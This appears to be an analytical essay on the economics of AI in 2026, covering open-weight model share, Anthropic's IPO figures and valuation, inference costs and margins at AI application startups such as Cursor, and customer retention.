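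Axios reported in *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that some companies were already moving to cheaper Chinese models before Kimi K3 appeared. Tunguz reports in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* that open-weight models accounted for 69.1 percent of the tokens that could be classed as open or closed on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among hundreds of models.

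That figure is easy to misread because OpenRouter attracts the developers who find switching easiest, and because it counts tokens, not dollars. If, for illustration, open models cost a tenth as much per token as closed ones, 69.1 percent of the tokens would bring in only about 18 percent of the money. If businesses combine cheap and expensive models, as Turck predicted, open models can handle most of the tokens on such a site while closed labs keep growing.

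### What the labs earn and what investors pay

Anthropic disclosed its finances in the S-1 it published in October 2026. According to the research firm Sacra, revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third. Almazora (2026) reported in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* that revenue for all of 2025 was $4.6 billion, with an operating loss of more than $8 billion.

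Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge, recorded because notes that investors can exchange for shares had become more valuable. The operating loss was $693 million. Not counting pay in shares and charitable gifts, Anthropic made $1.6 billion, or about 10 percent of revenue.

Anthropic's revenue looks a little larger than it would under another accounting method. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* describes how Anthropic counts everything a customer pays through Amazon's marketplace as revenue, and Amazon's share as a sales and marketing cost. If a customer pays $100 and Amazon keeps $20 (an invented share), Anthropic reports $100 of revenue. A company that counted only the money it received would report $80. Anthropic's method also raises its gross margin, because the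 $20 doesn't count as a direct cost.

OpenAI's figures are older and less certain. According to press reports collected by Dubach, its gross margin fell from 40 percent to about 33 percent in 2025, as the cost of answering users' requests roughly quadrupled to $8.4 billion. Its share sale is now likely in 2027, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

In February 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $840 billion, or 42 times its annualized revenue of $20 billion. Anthropic sold its shares in November at $83 each, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). That was 22 times its annualized revenue of about $68 billion, calculated as four times its third-quarter revenue.

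| Company and date | Valuation | Annualized revenue | Multiple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, early 2024 | $86 billion | $2 billion | 43 |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | $840 billion | $20 billion | 42 |
| Anthropic, early 2026 | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | $68 billion | 22 |

Anthropic's valuation roughly quadrupled during 2026, but its revenue grew faster, so the shares became cheaper relative to revenue. The valuation still depends on a great deal of growth. PitchBook (2026) calculated that an earlier valuation of $965 billion required 2030 revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion, with gross margins of 40 to 50 percent. If the required revenue rises in proportion to the valuation, a $1.5 trillion valuation requires roughly $540 billion to $700 billion, eight to ten times the third-quarter pace.

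### Who keeps the value

AI could be worth trillions to the people who use it and still be a poor business for the labs. Airlines changed the world, but by Dubach's figures they kept less than one cent of each dollar they took in between 1945 and 2000, and passengers got most of the benefit. Cahn compared airlines to rented chips, which have high fixed costs and low running costs. Dubach extends the comparison to models, which have the same cost structure.

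Suppose the best model does a job that is worth $1,000 to a customer. An open model costs $10 and does the job a little worse, for a result worth $900. The customer gains $890 from the open model, so they won't pay more than $110 for the best one. If the open model improves until its work is worth $980, the leading lab can charge at most $30, so it earns less even though AI has become more useful. A lab's prices therefore depend on how far ahead it is, and a valuation based on the total value of AI is too high.

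Where small differences in quality are worth a lot, even a small lead is enough for a company to charge more for its model. A coding agent that makes fewer mistakes saves hours of engineers' time, and Lambert, in *Open and closed models are on different exponentials*, calls coding agents the first area where a huge market will keep paying a substantial premium for better intelligence. Such a premium can last for years. Apple takes at least 80 percent of the smartphone industry's operating profit on about a fifth of the industry's sales, although its customers find it much harder to leave than customers of AI models do.

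So far the figures support the reply. Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, while much cheaper models were freely available. The number of businesses paying it over $100,000 a year rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900. This supports Turck's claim that the labs could prosper, but only partly supports his reason. He expected tools and applications to keep a company successful even if its model was ordinary. A coding agent is an application, but customers seem to pay extra for it because its underlying model is better.

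The premium may not last. Revenue growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, although Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects it to pick up again. Customers have also started to complain about the cost. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calls this "the most fair criticism of AI so far".

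If open models closed the gap, Anthropic would lose its price premium but would find it hard to shrink, because it would still have to pay for computing it has committed to buy. Tully counts $630 billion of computing contracts, of which about $441 billion can't be canceled. That is nearly 20 years' worth at the rate Anthropic was spending in the second quarter, so it is clearly planning for enormous growth.

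### The wrong size for venture capital

Sums like these led Turck to ask in 2024 whether venture capital was too small for AI. Labs needed billions of dollars, and much of it was coming from corporations such as Microsoft. He suggested that investing in labs might require giant funds, and mentioned a planned $40 billion Saudi fund.

Turck was right about the labs. In February 2026, OpenAI raised $110 billion from Amazon, SoftBank and Nvidia, none of which is a traditional venture firm. For comparison, startups of every kind raised $248.4 billion in 2023, by Turck's count. Anthropic then turned to the stock market, selling about 956 million new shares at $83 each, according to Anthropic (2026), for about $79 billion before fees.

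Turck also asked whether some companies might not need investors at all. If AI made workers ten times as productive, a handful of people, or even one, could build a company with $100 million in yearly revenue. The image generator Midjourney had already reached about $200 million with some 40 people and no outside investment. Venture capital could end up "uncomfortably barbelled", with labs that need too much money at one end, companies that need almost none at the other, and little in between for a fund of ordinary size.

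This half of the argument is weaker because it treats staff as a startup's main expense, whereas Cahn pointed out that most AI startups spend the most on computing. Midjourney is also a single example, and Turck only presumed that it was profitable. A tiny company can do without venture capital only if its customers pay more than its computing costs, and falling model prices help only if the company doesn't have to pass the savings on to customers.

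## Whether applications built on AI models can make money

Once a company has written an ordinary program, an extra hour of use costs it almost nothing. Subscription software companies therefore routinely have gross margins of 70 to 80 percent, according to Dotan (2025) in *Cursor's Popularity Has Come at a Cost*. A company whose application is built on someone else's AI model has to pay for inference, the running of the model, every time a customer uses the application. If customers pay a flat monthly fee, the heaviest users can cost the company more than they bring in.

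In 2024 Turck asked whether software companies could run on AI if inference costs took up a sizable part of their gross margin. He asked the same about search, where a challenger to Google would have to produce AI answers that cost much more than a page of links. He left both questions open.

### What a heavy user costs

Dylan Patel said on The MAD Podcast that input costs roughly $3 per million tokens and output roughly $10. Coding tools send a model far more text than they get back. Each request includes the relevant parts of the customer's code, usually 30,000 to 50,000 tokens, and an agent on a long job makes many such requests. Patel said that most of what coding companies pay for is therefore input.

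Suppose a customer pays $100 a month and triggers 400 model calls, each with 50,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. At Patel's prices, the 20 million input tokens cost $60 and the 400,000 output tokens cost $4.

| Case | Input | Output | Total cost | Gross margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | $60 | $4 | $64 | 36% |
| Storing repeated input cuts its cost by three quarters | $15 | $4 | $19 | 81% |
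| Prices halve but use triples | $90 | $6 | $96 | 4% |

The case in the second row is possible because much of the input is the same code, sent repeatedly. A system can store the model's processed version of that code and reload it, which is much cheaper than processing the code again. Patel said that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already built this, but that it was hard for everyone else to build. A startup that buys its tokens from a lab saves money only if the lab passes the saving on.

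In the third row, cheaper tokens make the business worse. This can easily happen with a flat fee, because customers have no reason to limit their use when a new agent can work for hours on its own.

Averages also hide which customers cause losses. Each call in the starting case costs 16 cents. If nine customers make 100 calls each and a tenth makes 5,000, the ten together pay $1,000 and cost $944 to serve, and the tenth accounts for $800 of that cost.

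Cursor, a coding tool made by the startup Anysphere, had this problem in 2025. Dotan reported that its gross margin was negative and that the biggest losses came from some individual subscribers whose use ran up huge bills with Anthropic. Contracts with companies had far better margins because they combined a fee per user with a charge for usage.

### Margins in 2025 and 2026

The investment firm ICONIQ surveyed about 300 executives, mostly at American companies with less than $100 million in revenue. The executives reported average gross margins on AI products of 41 percent in 2024 and 45 percent in 2025, and expected 52 percent in 2026, according to Upstarts Media's *Startups Are Learning What AI Profits Look Like*. Inference costs therefore take up a large part of the usual software margin, though that part is shrinking if the forecast is right.

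The fastest-growing AI startups have lower gross margins than steadier ones. *The State of AI 2025*, a report by the venture firm Bessemer (Bennett, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025), compares ten startups that reached about $125 million of annual revenue in their second year with a group that began at about $3 million and then quadrupled. The faster group had gross margins of about 25 percent, compared with about 60 percent for the steadier group. Bessemer owns shares in some of these companies and chose them because they were doing well, so typical startups probably have lower margins.

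Cursor spent $1.23 to deliver each dollar of revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2026, a margin of minus 23 percent, according to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*. Sacra estimates that by April Cursor was making a slight gross profit, because it had moved work to its own model, Composer, and to cheaper outside models.

Some of these margins look better than they should. The Information reports that some startups, including Cursor, count part of their inference bill as marketing. In the $64 example, moving $20 of the bill to marketing would raise the gross margin from 36 to 56 percent without reducing total spending.

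### Who pays for cheap AI

Turck suggested in 2024 that users should perhaps just enjoy "the explosion of VC-subsidized free services". A startup that charges $20 for $30 worth of computing needs investors to pay the other $10, and has to raise its price or cut its costs when they stop. Warp's *The problem with hypergrowth AI startups* suggests that a startup with $100 million of revenue might be sending $90 million of it to model labs. Warp makes a coding tool, so it is describing its competitors.

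OpenAI's losses are a less clear example. The company lost nearly $21 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.07 billion, according to accounts reported by Fortune (2026). But the direct cost of that revenue was $7.5 billion, while research and development cost $19.18 billion, so investors were mostly paying for future models. Some of the cost of free users may be counted under sales and marketing, which rose fivefold to $5.73 billion.

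Cursor's customers lost a subsidy in June 2025, when the company replaced a set number of requests with an allowance of computing at the labs' own prices. At those prices, $20 bought roughly 225 requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to Simplify. Some users ran out after a few prompts and faced charges they hadn't expected. Cursor's chief executive apologized and offered refunds.

The venture firm a16z argues that critics make too much of low short-term margins. It thinks the important question is whether subsidized users become paying ones, take the product into their companies and keep using it. Cursor fits that account quite well, since Sacra estimates that large companies now provide about 60 percent of its revenue. But a16z invests in companies that sell this way, and a subsidy works only if customers stay after it ends.

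### Thin and thick wrappers

A wrapper is an application whose core ability comes from someone else's model. "Thin wrapper" was the insult of 2023, Turck wrote, because a product that adds little to a model is easy to copy. He mentioned Jasper, a startup whose revenue had shot up before it ran into difficulties. But he thought that a young company could add enough over time to become a thick wrapper, and he described three ways to do it:

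- **Focus** on a specific problem, often in a single industry, because broader products are in the "kill zone" of the big technology companies.
- **Workflow**: build collaboration tools and deep integrations, meaning connections to the other software a customer uses for that problem.
- **Model work**: adapt models with specialized data, or combine large and small ones to suit the business.

The hardest test for an application company is a model lab launching the same product, as happened to Cursor. Anthropic, its main supplier, released the coding agent Claude Code in February 2025. By late 2025, Claude Code had more revenue than Cursor, according to Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*.

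Cursor's focus on programming didn't keep Anthropic from competing with it, but programmers work in every industry, and Turck listed coding assistants among the first uses of generative AI to catch on in large companies. A startup is probably safer if it works on a problem too small or too fiddly for an AI lab to bother with, though that also limits how big the startup can get. a16z's *Charts of the Week* offers some encouraging evidence for software built for specific industries. In early 2026, sales teams for this software were meeting their targets better than those for any other type of business software. However, those figures cover established public companies, so they are weak evidence about startups.

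Workflow held up better. After Claude Code had overtaken Cursor, Cursor's annualized revenue grew from $1.2 billion at the end of 2025 to $4 billion in May 2026, by Sacra's estimate. More than 50,000 engineering teams were using Cursor. Some of that growth came from a booming market, but clearly not all customers had left for Claude Code.

An application can keep its customers and still make little money from them. IDC (2026) pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI both supplied Cursor and competed with it, so Cursor's revenue could grow faster than its margin while each extra request went through their expensive models. A lab can also undercut its own customer. Ding estimates in *cursor's warchest, xai's redemption* that a developer using Claude Code pays about a fifth as much per token as Cursor pays Anthropic, so the $64 of tokens in the example would cost the developer about $13. Ding thinks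 Anthropic does this to drive resellers out, but that is a guess about motive. A lab could charge less simply because it doesn't have to pay another company's markup.

Cursor found a way out of this squeeze by developing its own model. It released Composer 2 in 2026, apparently building it on Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.5. O'Reilly (2026) reports that Composer 2 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on some major coding benchmarks and cost much less. This approach is close to what Turck recommended, and it helped turn Cursor's gross margin positive.

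But training better models takes more computing power than most startups can afford. In August 2026 SpaceX, which owns the AI lab xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor for about $60 billion. Cursor (2026) said the deal would give it the computing power to build stronger models that were "more economical to run". According to The Decoder, Cursor was probably more willing to sell because its suppliers were competing with it.

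Two weeks after the sale, OpenAI gave Cursor notice that it would stop providing models, and proposed 12 November as the cutoff. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said its reason was that Musk's companies had broken contracts and terms of service before. OpenAI could do this because its contract let it cancel after a change of owner.

It isn't clear how much losing OpenAI's models hurt Cursor. Its co-founder Michael Truell said they handled only 5 percent of the company's AI traffic (Hart, 2026, *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Model Supply After SpaceX's $60 Billion Acquisition*). Yet a Wired report summarized by Simplify says OpenAI had expected more than $1 billion a year from Cursor, which would be a quarter of Cursor's revenue in May. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless Cursor had already moved most of its work away from OpenAI's models. Either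 way, an application that can switch models quickly is less vulnerable to any one lab cutting it off.

Cursor did all three of the things Turck suggested and sold for 15 times its annualized revenue, an excellent result for an early investor. The sale is weaker evidence that a thick wrapper can last on its own, because Cursor needed an owner with chips and models. Coding is also the market the labs want most, so a startup in a field they want less may never face the same pressure.

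### Customers who don't stay

In 2025, Turck and Kabeer described an "AI premium" that went to anything growing fast, "retention concerns notwithstanding". Retention is the share of customers, or of their spending, that a company keeps from one period to the next. Growth figures can hide a retention problem for a long time, because customers on yearly contracts can't leave in the first year.

Two imaginary startups each sign $10 million of new yearly contracts in their first year and $20 million each year after. One keeps 90 percent of its revenue at each renewal and the other keeps 40 percent.

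| Year | Revenue, 90% renewed | Revenue, 40% renewed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $10 million | $10 million |
| 2 | $29 million | $24 million |
| 3 | $46 million | $30 million |
| 4 | $61 million | $32 million |

Both startups more than double in the second year, and an investor could easily value them alike. By the fourth year, the startup that loses more customers has almost stopped growing, because nearly all its new sales replace customers who left. It also has to keep paying for the marketing that brings in the replacements.

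Startups often advertise annual recurring revenue, which has no standard accounting rules. ChartMogul's *The AI churn wave* reports that some AI companies include trials and contracts that customers can leave after three months, and that 70 to 80 percent of those customers do leave. Turck was encouraged in 2024 that large companies had begun to pay for AI from their normal operating budgets, but contracts like these are effectively still trials.

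Kyle Poyar, who writes the newsletter Growth Unhinged, worked with ChartMogul to compare retention at 3,500 software companies and concluded that AI "has a tourist problem", meaning that many customers try a product out of curiosity and move on. The comparison included only around 200 AI companies; the other 3,300 or so sold ordinary software. According to Gainsight's *Why $100M AI Companies Are Failing at Renewals*, the investor Cassie Young called customers whom AI startups had named in their pitches to investors, and nine out of ten had already stopped using the product. That figure comes from podcast notes that don't give the number of calls, and Gainsight sells software for keeping customers.

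The best-known worry about AI coding companies concerns sites that let people build apps by describing them. Agnost AI's *Vibe Coding Platforms Have a Retention Problem Nobody's Talking About* reports that traffic fell from its peak by about 40 percent at Lovable and 64 percent at v0, and that Bolt's fell 27 percent. Traffic is a poor measure of revenue, though, since the visitors who left may never have paid.

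a16z gives a more hopeful account, based on dozens of leading AI companies. Many customers leave in the first three months, but those who remain tend to stay, and after about nine months their spending grows. If so, retention measured from the first month makes a good product look bad. The sample consists of top performers, however, so it can't tell an investor how often a startup reaches the later stage. The useful check is to wait for the tourists to leave and then see how many of the remaining customers renew at full price.

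### AI and subscription software

Many people in 2024 thought AI would end software subscriptions. Turck described two ways this might happen. Companies could use AI to write their own versions of the programs they rent, or a single AI system could run the whole business and make separate finance, sales and personnel software unnecessary. He thought both were "somewhat far away". He wrote that existing products were more likely to become more powerful as their makers built AI into them.

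Some established software companies have launched successful AI products. Intercom's brought in more than $100 million, according to Bennett and colleagues, whose firm has invested in Intercom. Turck later said in The Joe Reis Show's *The 2025 MAD Landscape w/ Matt Turck* (2025) that the established companies were "absolutely not lazy". The episode's description mentions a "struggle and tension" between them and startups.

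A more powerful product can have a lower margin. Suppose a program sells for $50 a month per user and has direct costs of $12, for a margin of 76 percent. An AI feature adds $10 of inference costs. If the company can't raise its price, the margin drops to 56 percent. If it charges $60, it makes the same $38 per user as before, but the margin is 63 percent. Software companies may therefore have lower margins even when AI hasn't reduced their profit in dollars.

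Bennett and colleagues also write that AI makes it easier to change suppliers, a threat that Turck's two scenarios leave out. Companies have long been stuck with the systems that hold their sales, finance and personnel records because moving the data took consultants years. AI can convert records between formats and write much of the connecting code, and the Bessemer report claims that some moves now take a day. New companies can then win customers from the old ones without anyone giving up subscriptions.

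Easy switching would also weaken the workflow defense for startups, since customers who can leave an old supplier in a day could leave a startup just as fast. So far, switching has been easy mostly for small and medium-sized companies. Bessemer expects large manufacturers with complicated supply chains to keep their main business systems for many more years.
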